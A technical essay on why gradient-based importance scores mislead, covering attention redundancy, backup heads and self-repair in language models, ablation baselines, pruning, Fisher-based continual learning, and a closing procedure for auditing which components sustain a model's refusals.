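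Redundancy of this kind can arise inside a single attention head. In an example from Edin and colleagues, a head gives three words the attention weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and their values are 1, 1 and 0, so the output is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. If the first word's score is removed, the softmax moves its weight to the second word, which has the same value, and the output is still 1. Removing only the second word's score also leaves the output at 1. Removing both scores moves all the weight to the third word, and the output falls to 0.

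The gradient of a score follows in three steps, with wⱼ for the weight on word j, sⱼ for its score, and gⱼ for the gradient of the metric with respect to wⱼ:

1. Raising sⱼ raises its own weight at the rate wⱼ(1 − wⱼ) and lowers every other weight wₖ at the rate wⱼwₖ.
2. By the chain rule, ∂M/∂sⱼ = gⱼwⱼ(1 − wⱼ) − Σ gₖwⱼwₖ, where the sum covers all the other words.
3. The weights sum to one, so 1 − wⱼ is the sum of the other weights. Substituting this gives ∂M/∂sⱼ = wⱼ × Σ wₖ(gⱼ − gₖ).

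Each term compares word j with one other word. The term is zero if the other word has no weight, or if attending to either word helps equally. In the example, the second word has the same value as the first and the third has no weight, so the sum is zero. The gradient vanishes because the head loses as much from attending less to one word as it gains from attending more to the other. Saturation is not the cause, since the sigmoid is steepest at a weight of 0.5, where wⱼ(1 − wⱼ) reaches its maximum of 0.25.

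Edin and colleagues looked for such cases in seven models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They took the attention patterns that mattered most to the output and counted those in which every word with more than 1% of the weight had nearly the same gradient gⱼ. Every input contained some, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, removing the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each alone. The way they chose the cases almost guarantees this gap, so the counts are more informative, though they depend on the cut-offs.

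### GIM's changes to the gradient

Their remedy, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), leaves the model's forward pass alone and changes three things in the backward pass:

- **Softmax.** GIM recomputes the attention weights after dividing all the scores by 2, which spreads the weight more evenly, and uses these flatter weights in the gradient. Words with different values then get enough weight to keep the sum above from vanishing.
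- **Normalisation.** GIM holds the normalisation divisor fixed, as RelP does.
- **Multiplication.** Where the network multiplies two signals that both depend on the same input, GIM halves the gradient.

The gradient is halved because it otherwise counts an input twice when that input feeds both the query and the key. Suppose the input is 3, the query is 4 times the input and the key is 5 times the input. Their product is 12 × 15 = 180, and setting the input to zero removes all of it. The gradient is 4 × 15 + 5 × 12 = 120, which predicts a fall of 360. Halving corrects the prediction for full removal but makes it too small for a slight change. If the input falls from 3 to 2.9, the product falls by 11.8, while the ordinary gradient predicts 12 and the halved gradient predicts 6. A single head usually supplies only part of a later head's input, and it may affect the query much more than the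 key. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that halving is too coarse in such cases.

A slightly more realistic version of the three-word example shows what the softmax change does. The values are the same as before, and the scores are 5, 5 and 0, which give weights of 0.498, 0.498 and 0.003.

| Change | True fall in output | Plain gradient | With GIM's flatter weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score falls from 5 to 0 | 0.003 | 0.008 | 0.095 |
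| Both scores fall from 5 to 0 | 0.330 | 0.017 | 0.189 |

For removing one score, the plain gradient's estimate is closer to the true fall, and GIM's is almost 30 times too high. For removing both, the plain gradient's estimate is about 20 times too small, and GIM's is a little over half the true fall.

The second row can describe a single patch, because patching an earlier head that helps write both keys lowers both scores at once. The patch has a large effect but the head's gradient is tiny, so attribution patching misses a head that exact single removal would detect. The query-key correction doesn't help, because it applies to one key at a time and not to the earlier head.

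### Two tests with opposite results

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark scores circuits on choosing names, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and school science. One of its measures is the fraction of the model's logit difference that a circuit retains, averaged over circuits of increasing size. GIM, applied to the connections between components, averaged 2.13 on this measure, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG and 0.93 for plain edge attribution patching. GIM scored best on ten of the eleven model-task combinations.

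The benchmark also includes exact patching of one connection at a time, on the three combinations of model and task where this was computationally feasible. On names in GPT-2 small, exact patching scored 2.30 and GIM 2.24. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, exact patching scored only 1.21 on names and 0.85 on multiple-choice questions, while GIM scored 2.02 and 2.47. Ranking connections by their exact individual effects can therefore produce worse circuits than ranking them by a rough estimate of their joint effects. Part of the gap may have another cause, because the five-step correction from Zhang and Wang also estimates the effects of single connections, yet it scored higher than exact patching on the same two tasks, at 1.76 and 1.33.

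Scores above 1 usually come from circuits that leave out components that work against the answer. The benchmark's other measure penalises any departure from the full model's behaviour, in either direction. GIM only tied with EAP-IG on that measure, at 0.07 each (lower is better). Edin and colleagues suggest this is because GIM is better at telling helpful components from harmful ones, while the measure ignores the sign of the scores. They also consider the measure flawed because it penalises a method for correctly finding harmful components.

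It is also unclear how much of GIM's success comes from dealing with redundancy. Edin and colleagues switched off one of its changes at a time in tests that scored the words of a prompt, but nobody has published the same breakdown for circuits. One test replaced the top-ranked words with blanks and measured the fall in the model's output. Averaged over five models and six datasets, the score was 0.67 for the full method, 0.66 without the softmax change, 0.55 without the fixed normalisation and 0.36 without the halving. The softmax change helped somewhat more on a second test, which removed the lowest-ranked words.

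Zhang and Wang compared GIM and plain attribution patching with the exact effects of patching one head at a time. Measured again by error on the five largest effects, GIM was less accurate on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. The exception was the years task in GPT-2 small, where its error was slightly lower. On the names task in the same model, GIM's error was 54.7%, compared with 18.1% for attribution patching. On the facts task in Llama-3.1 8B, GIM's top five heads included 24% of the true top five, compared with 46% for attribution patching.

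These results are compatible with the benchmark because the two tests measure different quantities. GIM estimates the effect of changing several interacting scores together, and the first row of the table above shows how far such an estimate can exceed the effect of changing one. Two details weaken the comparison. Zhang and Wang describe their version of GIM as changing only the softmax. Also, in a smaller test that covered all the heads of Pythia-410M, GIM had a lower error than attribution patching, at 2.6% against 4.4%.

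### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Redundancy can also involve separate heads. In GPT-2 small, three heads are mainly responsible for copying the right name to the output on prompts like the one about Mary and John. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the logit difference by only 0.28 from its original value of 2.57, because eight other heads, known as backup name-movers, make up for the loss. Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the total from removing each head alone.

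Whole layers can also compensate for one another. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed attention layers from a language model while it recalled facts, and found that another attention layer would then contribute more. They also found that late MLP layers lower the score of whichever word is currently most likely. Removing an earlier component that supports that word can therefore cause these layers to lower its score less, partly offsetting the removal. The compensation appeared even in models trained without dropout, which switches parts off at random during training and so might be expected to produce backups.

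Normalisation can compensate for a removed component even if no other component changes its output. Suppose the first coordinate of the residual stream supports the right answer. One head writes (3, 0) and everything else writes (3, 4), for a total of (6, 4), which normalisation scales to length 1. The first coordinate is then 6/7.21 = 0.83. Without the head, the total is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the first coordinate is 0.60. It would have fallen to 0.42 if the divisor had stayed at 7.21, so the rescaling hides almost half of the head's effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, identified this rescaling as one source of self-repair, the general name for compensation by the rest of a network when a component is removed. Another was a set of late MLP neurons that counteract an earlier head's output, and do so less when the head is removed.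 They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

### Finding a backup that is doing nothing

Some backup components look irrelevant in the intact model, even when they are removed. In the earlier example, M = a + b − ab, the gradient for b and the effect of removing b are both zero when every component is active. They are also zero for a third component c that has no influence on M at all. Gong and colleagues prove more generally that two components can have the same activation, gradient and removal effect in the intact model, yet only one becomes important after a given set of other components is removed. No score built from those three quantities can distinguish the two components.

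Their method therefore measures each candidate twice:

1. Choose a set of primary components, such as the three name-copying heads.
2. Remove each candidate from the intact model and record how much the output changes.
3. Remove the primary set, then remove each candidate from what is left and record the change again.
4. Rank the candidates by how much the effect grew between steps 2 and 3.

They tested how well different scores separate the eight known backup heads from the other heads in GPT-2 small. The figures below give the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing would score 0.5.

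| Score | Measured on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | Intact model | 0.581 |
| Exact single removal | Intact model | 0.603 |
| Attribution patching | Intact model | 0.650 |
| AtP* with GradDrop | Intact model | 0.665 |
| Gradient | After removing the primary heads | 0.767 |
| Growth in AtP* score | Both | 0.938 |
| Growth in removal effect | Both | 0.941 |

On the intact model, exact removal was worse at finding backups than attribution patching and AtP*, and only slightly better than EAP-IG. When the researchers compared both states, gradients did almost as well as exact removal. The choice of states to compare mattered much more than the accuracy of the estimate.

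Removing other sets of three heads that damaged the output by a similar amount gave an average of 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of the primary heads in particular, not to damage in general. With the primary heads removed, freezing the recovered heads at their intact outputs sharply reduced the model's preference for the right name, which is better evidence than the ranking alone that these heads carry out the repair.

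The method has two drawbacks. First, it requires knowing the primary set in advance, which is easy for the best-studied circuit in the field and harder elsewhere. In eight other models, the researchers could show only that the components they added to a circuit worked better than random ones. Second, the measure of output change shrinks on prompts where the model is confident. With two possible answers, it reduces to p(1 − p) times the squared change in the logit difference, so a prompt with p = 0.999 contributes very little. An unweighted version scored 0.905, so the weighting did no harm on this task, but GPT-2 small is not very confident on it.

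### Standby or counterweight?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that backups switch on at all. They argue that most backups already oppose the primary component in the intact model, and that removing the primary component only ends this opposition. Full removal can't settle the question because it gives only one data point, so they varied the strength of the primary component's signal in steps.

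The task was to judge statements true or false, in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, one or two neurons carried a little over half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers set the signal in these neurons to a chosen strength λ, where 1 is the intact value, 0 contains no information about the answer, and −1 is the value from the matching statement with the opposite answer. They then measured the contribution E of each later component at each strength. Between −1 and 1, it followed a nearly straight line:

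E = own + γλ.

Here "own" is what the component contributes when the signal is absent, and γ is how strongly it responds to the signal. A component that switched on when the signal was lost would give a flat line and then a bend. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 explained 65% to 91% of the variation in the contributions at ½ and −½, depending on the model. Of the 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these slopes were negative. That share may not be typical, because the 81 were chosen because the words they promote or suppress include some about truth or falsehood. On the names task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that could be tested followed the line, all with negative slopes.

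A straight-line response can also make a component look like a dormant backup. If a component's own contribution is 1 and its γ is −1, then E is 0 in the intact model and 1 when the signal is gone. The component seems inactive in the intact model because its support for the answer and its opposition to the signal cancel. This account is consistent with Gong and colleagues' measurement but proposes a different mechanism. A score at λ = 1 gives only the sum of "own" and γ, so separating them requires a score at a second value of λ. The weights can partly substitute for that second score, since the size of γ was correlated (0.73) with how closely the primary neuron's output direction matched the direction the later component reads.

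Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to normalisation. A single neuron adds little to the length of the residual stream, so removing one may rescale the rest less than removing an attention head does. Gong and colleagues found that the backup heads in GPT-2 small stood out more when they held normalisation fixed, so normalisation doesn't explain those heads either.

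### Direct and indirect effects that cancel

Compensation also makes gradient estimates less reliable. A component can affect the output directly, through what it adds to the residual stream, and indirectly, through later components that read it. The patch effect is the sum of these two effects. If they have opposite signs and similar sizes, a small error in estimating one can bring the estimated sum close to zero.

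Kramár and colleagues found this among neurons in Pythia-12B. For three of the worst false negatives, the direct effect was 12.2, 5.35 and 0 times the size of the total effect. A ratio of 12.2 could mean a direct effect of 12.2 and an indirect effect of −11.2, for a total of 1. If attribution patching then overestimated the size of the indirect effect by 9%, its estimate of the total would be about zero. For the neuron with a ratio of 5.35, an error of 23% would be enough. The third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between indirect routes.

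GradDrop, their remedy, blocks the indirect routes one layer at a time:

1. Pick a layer and set the gradient through its output to zero, which is equivalent to holding that output at its clean value.
2. Compute the attribution patching estimate for every component, and take its absolute value.
3. Repeat for all L layers, add up the results and divide by L − 1.

The divisor is L − 1 because a component's estimate is zero when its own layer is blocked. Suppose the neuron above is in a 12-layer model and its indirect effect runs through one later layer. The ordinary estimate is 12.2 − 12.2 = 0. Blocking that later layer gives 12.2, and blocking any other gives 0, so the GradDrop score is 12.2/11 = 1.1. This is close to the true total of 1 only by coincidence, but any clearly non-zero score puts the neuron on the list for exact patching. The method needs one backward pass per layer, or about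 half that if the program reuses intermediate results.

Exact patching would give an effect of 1 for a neuron that directly pushes the output by 12.2. The effect of 1 correctly describes what happens when the neuron changes, but it is a poor measure of how much the neuron contributes while the model is running normally.

### What to put in the component's place

Removing a component also requires a replacement value, and Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, show that the result depends heavily on which value is used. The replacement deletes information that the rest of the network needs, but it can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. Only the damage from deletion reflects the component's importance. To minimize spoofing, they replace the component with the constant value that does the least damage across all the prompts of a task.

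On the names task in GPT-2 small, the damage measured this way for the median head or MLP layer was 11% of the damage from setting the component to zero. It was 18% of the damage from replacing the component's value with its value on a random other prompt, 33% for its average value, and 89% for its value on a prompt with different names. By this standard, setting components to zero makes the typical one look about nine times as important as it is. Self-repair makes components look less important than they are, so the two errors can partly offset each other unnoticed.

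Replacing a component's output with the best constant can also hide its importance. If the component writes the same useful vector on every prompt of the task, that vector is the best constant, and the component's measured importance is zero. Substituting its output from a matched contrast prompt also gives zero if the component writes the same vector there. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) treats this as a difference between contribution and causal effect. In its test on a known circuit, removing the task from the prompt changed the contributions of the relevant components, but not of those that act as a fixed bias. Leaving out the fixed components makes sense when explaining why the model outputs "Mary" on one prompt and "John" on another, but less sense when listing everything that has to work for the model to output either name.

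### Which kind of importance?

A primary head might add 3 to the logit difference, while a backup head adds nothing when the primary head is working and 2.7 when the primary head is removed. The logit difference would then be 3 with both heads or with the primary head alone, 2.7 with the backup alone, and 0 with neither.

| Measure | Primary head | Backup head | Irrelevant head |
|---|---|---|---|
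| Single removal | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Removal after the other is gone | 3 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Direct effect in the intact model | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1.65 | 1.35 | 0 |

Single removal is the right measure for predicting what would happen if one part failed or were edited. Removing the primary head causes a loss of 0.3, so a higher score would be a wrong prediction. Single removal is also the easiest measure to check. But a low score doesn't show that the head plays a small part in the behaviour, or that removing several low-scoring heads together would be safe.

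Joint removal answers that last question, and it is the natural measure for a circuit, which has to work when everything else in the network is replaced. Edin and colleagues say that if an intervention would change several interacting attention scores, the estimate should be of their joint effect, and otherwise of the individual one. They admit that GIM simply assumes the first case. It is hard to choose which components to remove together. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Almost any component may also start to matter once enough of the network is missing, so a large joint effect is informative only if there was a good reason to group those components.

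The direct effect describes what a component contributes while the model works normally, so self-repair can't hide it. Researchers who diagram a model's computation often use a version of it for each connection. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) measures how strongly one part affects another by blocking the gradient at all the parts in between. It notes that these scores are local to the prompt, and because they are gradients, they can still vanish in a saturated function. A direct effect on the output also misses everything that works through other components. A head that only supplies a key for a later head has no direct effect on the output. Ahmad and colleagues think this explains why earlier studies, which measured direct effects on the output, found compensating components only in late layers.

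The Shapley value averages what a component adds over all possible orders. The primary head adds 3 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes after the backup, so it gets 1.65. The shares always sum to the total, and a backup gets credit even if no one names the primary set. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) uses this rule to divide a head's importance among its query, key and value, which is practical because three parts have only eight combinations. Each additional part doubles the number of combinations, so larger problems need sampling.

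However, no actual removal in this example changes the output by 1.65, and a head with no backup that always contributes 1.65 would get the same share. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026), which scores the inputs of robot-control models, therefore reports interactions separately from Shapley values. The interaction between two inputs is the result with both, minus the results with each alone, plus the result with neither. For the two heads above, this is 3 − 3 − 2.7 + 0 = −2.7. For two heads that simply add their contributions, it would be 0. A negative value can mean that the parts are redundant or that one suppresses the other. Ahmad and colleagues needed intermediate strengths to resolve the same ambiguity.

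## What happens when weights are kept or discarded by such scores?

A wrong score for an attention head does damage only if someone acts on it, and engineers do act on scores for individual weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In pruning, they delete the weights with the lowest scores to make a network smaller and faster. In continual learning, they train a network on one task after another and use scores to decide which weights a new task may change. In both cases, false negatives measurably reduce accuracy.

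### Why trained weights all look unimportant

Training moves each weight against its gradient, averaged over many examples. It settles where this average is zero for every weight, since otherwise another small step would lower the loss. A first-order estimate of the effect of deleting a weight multiplies the weight by its average gradient. After training, this estimate is therefore close to zero for every weight, whether or not the network needs that weight.

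This can happen without saturation. Suppose a network has a single weight w, and its loss on an example with target t is ½(w − t)². If the two training examples have targets of 2 and 4, training settles at w = 3. The gradients there are 1 and −1, which cancel, yet setting w to zero would raise the average loss from 0.5 to 5.

Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, dropped the first-order term and scored each weight by the next term of the Taylor series:

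score = ½hw²,

where h is the curvature of the loss with respect to that weight. In the example h is 1 and the score is 4.5, which is exactly the rise in loss. Computing these curvatures for a whole network takes about as much work as computing its gradient.

The score was tested on a network that read handwritten zip codes and had 2,578 adjustable weights. Deleting low-scoring weights raised the error much less than deleting the smallest weights, and the predicted rise matched the actual one for about the first 800 deletions. After that, the error rose more than predicted, partly because the prediction adds up the effects of single deletions and ignores interactions such as redundancy. Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, included these interactions and reported that the simpler score often removes the wrong weights.

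Measuring curvature does not solve the saturation problem either. Le Cun and colleagues used a squared error, but with cross-entropy loss the curvature vanishes along with the gradient as the model becomes confident, as it did for component A in the earlier two-prompt example. In *Magnificent Minified Models* (2023), pruning by the curvature-based Optimal Brain Damage score did worse than pruning at random.

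### Using the size of each example's gradient

Gradients that cancel in the average can still be large on individual examples. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, therefore multiplied gradient by activation on each example and took the absolute value before averaging. If the products follow a bell curve centred on zero, this average is about 0.8 times their standard deviation, so the score measures how much the products for a component vary across examples.

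They compared their score with the exact effect of removing each feature map (the output of one filter) from image classifiers. Within each layer of a network that identified bird species, the rank correlation with exact removal was 0.73 for their score and 0.59 for Optimal Brain Damage. Across all layers of another network, trained on ImageNet, Optimal Brain Damage did better, with a correlation of 0.72 against 0.55 for their score, even after they rescaled their score layer by layer. A later paper, *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019), also found that a first-order score agreed well with true importance in a range of deep networks.

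However, the score can miss an important weight. If both targets in the example above are 3, the weight fits both examples perfectly and both gradients are zero, but deleting it does as much damage as before. This contradicts the explanation of the score in *Stability Based Filter Pruning for Accelerating Deep CNNs* (2018), which says that a weight is evidently useless if its gradient has a mean near zero and a low variance.

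| Score for deleting the weight | Targets 2 and 4 | Targets 3 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average gradient × weight | 0 | 0 |
| Average size of (gradient × weight) | 3 | 0 |
| ½ × curvature × weight² | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| True rise in loss | 4.5 | 4.5 |

This measure can't distinguish a weight that works correctly on every example from one that does nothing. The good correlations in image networks suggest that few of their components were misjudged in this way, probably because the networks still made errors or were unsure on many images.

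### Gradient scores in language models

Work on language models still uses both approaches. *Frustratingly Easy Task-aware Pruning for Large Language Models* (2025) assumes that a well-trained model has an average gradient near zero and starts from the second-order term. *The LLM Surgeon* (2023) starts from the same assumption but adds first-order corrections because the gradient may not be zero in practice. *TriSP* (2026) describes first-order scores as a principled estimate whose main drawback is the memory needed to store a gradient for every weight.

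Jamshidi and Shvets (2026) report a much less favourable result in *PALS*. They deleted half the weights of LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta, and varied how they spread the deletions across its 32 layers. Each layer lost between 45% and 55% of its weights, and layers with higher importance scores lost fewer. Within each layer, they always used the same gradient-free rule to choose which weights to delete. The table gives the pruned model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text. The intact model's perplexity was 5.33.

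| How the layers shared the deletions | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| By the size of the gradient | 47.32 |
| By gradient × weight | 38.61 |
| At random | 24.37 |
| Equally | 12.92 |
| By the size of the largest activations | 10.96 |

An uninformative score should do about as well as a random one. To do reliably worse, it would have to give low scores to the most important layers. Jamshidi and Shvets suggest that this could happen if the layers with small gradients are those that have finished learning. They also suggest that a gradient, which describes the effect of tiny changes, may be a poor guide to the effect of deleting half a layer. They call both explanations speculative.

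These results are not enough to decide between them. The gradient and random results appear to come from single runs on one model, and one random draw for 32 layers could easily be lucky or unlucky. A separate run using the size of the gradient gave 45.23, so the poor result is at least repeatable. The activation score brought almost no benefit on LLaMA-3-8B and none on Mistral-7B, and the paper does not report gradient scores for those models.

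### Protecting weights with squared gradients

A network that learns a new task usually loses its skill at old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced, attaches a spring to each weight. While the network learns the new task, it minimises

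L = L_new + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²,

where wᵢ* is the weight's value after the old task, Fᵢ is its importance score and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. A weight with a high score has a stiff spring, and one with a score near zero can move freely.

The score Fᵢ is the weight's Fisher information. To compute it exactly:

1. For each input from the old task, take every possible answer in turn.
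2. Find the gradient of that answer's log-probability with respect to the weight, and square it.
3. Average the squares over the answers, in proportion to the probability that the model gives each one.
4. Average the results over the inputs.

Squaring prevents the gradients from cancelling, and near a minimum the result approximates the curvature.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the scores by adding noise to the weights of a network that had learned to play the video game Breakout. Noise concentrated on low-scoring weights did less harm than noise spread evenly, so the scores were informative. But noise confined to changes that should have had no effect, according to the Fisher information, did as much harm as noise concentrated on low-scoring weights. They concluded that the method was "over-confident about certain parameters being unimportant". The kind of confidence discussed in earlier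 sections cannot explain this result, because the network did not choose its moves through a softmax over right and wrong answers.

Many programs save computation by using only the correct answer in step 2. The result is called the empirical Fisher, and it shrinks much faster. The loss gradient for a weight that feeds the logit of answer k is (pₖ − yₖ) times the activation that the weight multiplies, so Liu and Chang write its score as the average of

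(pₖ − yₖ)² × activation².

For the right answer, the first factor is (1 − p)². The exact version averages the two cases, weighted by the model's own probabilities, which gives p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

| p | Empirical Fisher, (1 − p)² | Exact Fisher, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 |
| 0.999 | 0.000001 | 0.000999 |

Between the top and bottom rows, the empirical factor falls 160,000-fold and the exact factor falls 240-fold. Squaring also makes the empirical average more lopsided. In the earlier example of 99 prompts with p = 0.999 and one with p = 0.6, the uncertain prompt has about 80% of the weight in an average of plain gradients, 99.9% in the empirical Fisher, and 71% in the exact Fisher.

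Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, had already warned that the empirical Fisher approaches zero when a network fits all its training data, while the true curvature generally does not. Only the empirical Fisher vanishes under squared error, but under cross-entropy the exact factor also vanishes, though more slowly.

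### Reversing the logits

To fix this, Liu and Chang flip the sign of every logit while computing the scores. A confidently correct network then assigns the correct answer a low probability, so its gradients are large. With two possible answers, the factor (1 − p)² becomes p², which is 0.36 at p = 0.6 and 0.998 at p = 0.999. Training on the new task then uses the ordinary logits.

In one reported test, a network learned 50 classes of ImageNet images and then ten more groups of five, without access to the earlier images. Its final accuracy on all 100 classes was 5.76% with plain EWC and 58.94% with reversed logits. A network that knew only the last five classes could score at most 5%, so plain EWC had preserved almost nothing. With the classes divided into ten equal groups instead, accuracy was 10.60% with plain EWC and 35.02% with reversed logits.

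In another experiment, a model that handles images and text was trained on four tasks in sequence. The second, NLVR2, asks whether a statement about a pair of photographs is true. With plain EWC, accuracy on NLVR2 fell from 72.85% to 52.13% by the end of training, so the model lost 90.66% of its gain over guessing. With reversed logits, it lost 27.48% of that gain. The model learned the later tasks equally well under both methods.

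Memory Aware Synapses (MAS), an alternative to EWC, doesn't use the loss. It measures how sensitive the squared length of the network's output vector is to each weight (*Memory Aware Synapses*, 2017). Liu and Chang analyse a version that uses the length itself, where the gradient for logit zₖ is zₖ divided by the length of the whole logit vector. This gradient doesn't shrink as the network becomes more confident, but its magnitude depends on the logit's size and not its sign. The weights for a class with a large negative logit can therefore get almost as much protection as those for the correct class. Liu and Chang call this redundant protection, and it leaves fewer weights free for new tasks.

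The next table gives an example for an image with three possible classes. Its numbers are the factors that multiply the activation (or its square), so they can be compared only within a row.

| | Right class, logit 8 | Wrong class, logit 1 | Wrong class, logit −6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 0.0000008 | 0.0000008 | 0.0000000000007 |
| MAS | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Reversed logits | 1.00 | 0.0000008 | 0.998 |

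Here, reversing the logits protects the rejected class even more than MAS does. The reversed probabilities sum to one and the lowest logit gets the largest share, so a wrong class can contribute a lot. Liu and Chang expect wrong classes to contribute little, which is true when many of them have similar logits. If nine classes share the total equally, each has a probability of 1/9 and a factor of only 0.012. In an example they measured on small photographs, the right class's weights had a total score of 41.4, compared with 2.5 to 11.1 for four other classes. The MAS scores were 25.5 for the right class and 8.5 to 18.1 for the others.

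Liu and Chang's claim that protecting a rejected class is redundant is also debatable. They argue that an extreme negative logit hardly affects the probabilities. That holds for small changes, but a new task that raised the logit from −6 to 9 would change the answer. They are judging importance by local sensitivity, which is the mistake they identify in EWC. Their results do suggest that MAS spreads its protection too widely, since it performed much worse than reversed logits in every test.

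### Is the shrinkage to blame?

Small scores alone cannot explain the forgetting. The penalty depends only on the product of λ and Fᵢ, so if every score is 1,000 times too small, multiplying λ by 1,000 restores the same training. The harm must come from scores that shrink by different amounts, or from a λ too low to make up for the small scores.

Scores shrink unevenly. In Liu and Chang's example, reversing the logits raised the correct class's total from 0.219 to 41.4, a factor of about 190. For the other classes the factor ranged from 18 to nearly 1,800, so no single value of λ could turn one set of scores into the other. The shrinkage can also differ between tasks. If a network answers one task with p = 0.999 and another with p = 0.9, the empirical factor is 10,000 times smaller for the first task.

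But Liu and Chang do not show how much of the forgetting this caused. They report testing different penalty strengths only for their own method, which did best with λ between 10,000 and 20,000. Given the factor of 190, plain EWC would need a λ in the millions to protect the right class's weights equally well. Its near-total forgetting in the 50-class test is what one would expect if the penalty were far too weak.

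Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, ran a fairer comparison, tuning λ separately for each way of computing the scores. On handwritten digits, every method that used all the training examples reached about 99.1%, although the best λ differed by orders of magnitude. There, a stronger penalty did make up for smaller scores. Small colour photographs gave a harder test:

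| How the scores were computed | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Exact Fisher, all training examples | 84.9% |
| Exact Fisher, 500 examples | 84.6% |
| One answer per example, drawn from the model's probabilities | 83.8% |
| Correct answer only (empirical Fisher) | 83.3% |
| Correct answer only, combining each batch before squaring | 83.4% |
| No protection | 69.5% |

The exact version was 1.6 points ahead of the empirical one, or about 1.6 standard errors if the runs were independent. This is modest evidence that uneven scores do harm. The difference is much smaller than Liu and Chang's gain of 53 points, but their task was also harder. Their network had to choose among all the classes it had seen, while van de Ven's had to choose only between the two in the current task.

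Kunstner and colleagues recommend drawing one answer per example because it is correct on average and takes no more computation than the empirical version. But the estimate is noisy when the network is confident. At p = 0.999, only one draw in a thousand gives a wrong answer, and that draw contributes about a million times as much as each of the others. This noise may be why the method did no better than 83.8%. Van de Ven advises computing the Fisher exactly on fewer examples if time is short.

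Liu and Chang's published code averages the gradients in a batch before squaring them, which further complicates their comparison. Van de Ven found the same practice in PyCIL, the software library on which Liu and Chang built their experiments. Averaging first lets positive and negative gradients cancel, which squaring was supposed to prevent. With gradients of 1 and −1, squaring first gives an average of 1, while averaging first gives 0. For 128 unrelated gradients centred on zero, averaging first makes the score about 128 times smaller.

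Reversed logits also largely avoid this cancellation. The network was not trained to minimise the reversed loss, so its gradients need not average to zero, and examples of the same class mostly push that class's weights in the same direction. The gain from 5.76% to 58.94% could come from undoing saturation, avoiding cancellation within batches, or making the penalty strong enough. Van de Ven's results suggest that cancellation does not play a large role once λ is tuned, since combining batches did not hurt performance there. Separating the other two explanations would require tuning λ for plain EWC on Liu and Chang's tasks.

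## How should a reliable behaviour be audited?

An auditor uses importance scores to decide which components to examine, whereas engineers act on them directly when they prune or protect weights. Suppose a model refuses all 1,000 dangerous requests in a test set, and an auditor wants to know which components keep it refusing. The auditor would face the same problem with a model that almost always answers correctly.

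The pass rate is a poor guide to which components matter. A very small change to any component leaves all 1,000 refusals in place, so the gradient of the pass rate is zero for every component. Even removing a component can leave the rate at 100%. Suppose refusing leads complying by 8 logits, with component A contributing 5, component B contributing 5, and the rest of the network contributing −2. Removing either A or B would still leave refusing ahead by 3 logits.

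| Components removed | Margin in logits | Probability of refusing | Most likely response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0.9997 | Refusal |
| A | 3 | 0.95 | Refusal |
| B | 3 | 0.95 | Refusal |
| A and B | −2 | 0.12 | Compliance |

The gradient of the probability predicts that removing A will lower the probability by 0.0017, but the actual drop is 0.047. The margin immediately shows the loss of 5 logits.

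A wider margin means that a larger change is needed to break the behaviour, and a gradient is less informative about larger changes. A few borderline requests can dominate an average of loss gradients even when many easy ones are added, and the easy ones may depend on different components. It therefore makes sense to sort the test prompts by margin and score each band separately.

### A procedure

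1. Measure the margin with a logit difference, which the output softmax doesn't flatten.
2. Pair each prompt with a matched prompt on which the behaviour fails to appear.
3. Compute attribution patching scores with gradients from both runs.
4. Screen all the components, and list those that rank high in either run.
5. Add components whose scores look unreliable.
6. Patch everything on the list exactly, one component at a time.
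7. Patch groups of components that might back one another up.
8. Test a random sample of the components that never made the list.

The core of this procedure comes from Kramár and colleagues, who recommend screening with gradients, verifying the leading candidates by exact patching, and then running a statistical check for missed components. The other steps are reasonable precautions against failures described in earlier sections, but the full sequence is not an established protocol.

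### Choosing the comparison

For refusal, a matched pair might be "How can I poison my neighbour's dog?" and "How can I feed my neighbour's dog?" A correctly working model refuses the first and answers the second. Patching activations between the two prompts tests which components carry the difference between a harmful request and a harmless one. Components that respond identically to both prompts score zero, even if refusal depends on them. Replacing activations with their averages over varied text can expose some of these components.

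If the auditor has found a dangerous request that the model wrongly answered, they can pair it with a similar one that the model refused to investigate a different question, which is what was missing when the behaviour failed. Such pairs are rare for a reliable model, so they are worth keeping.

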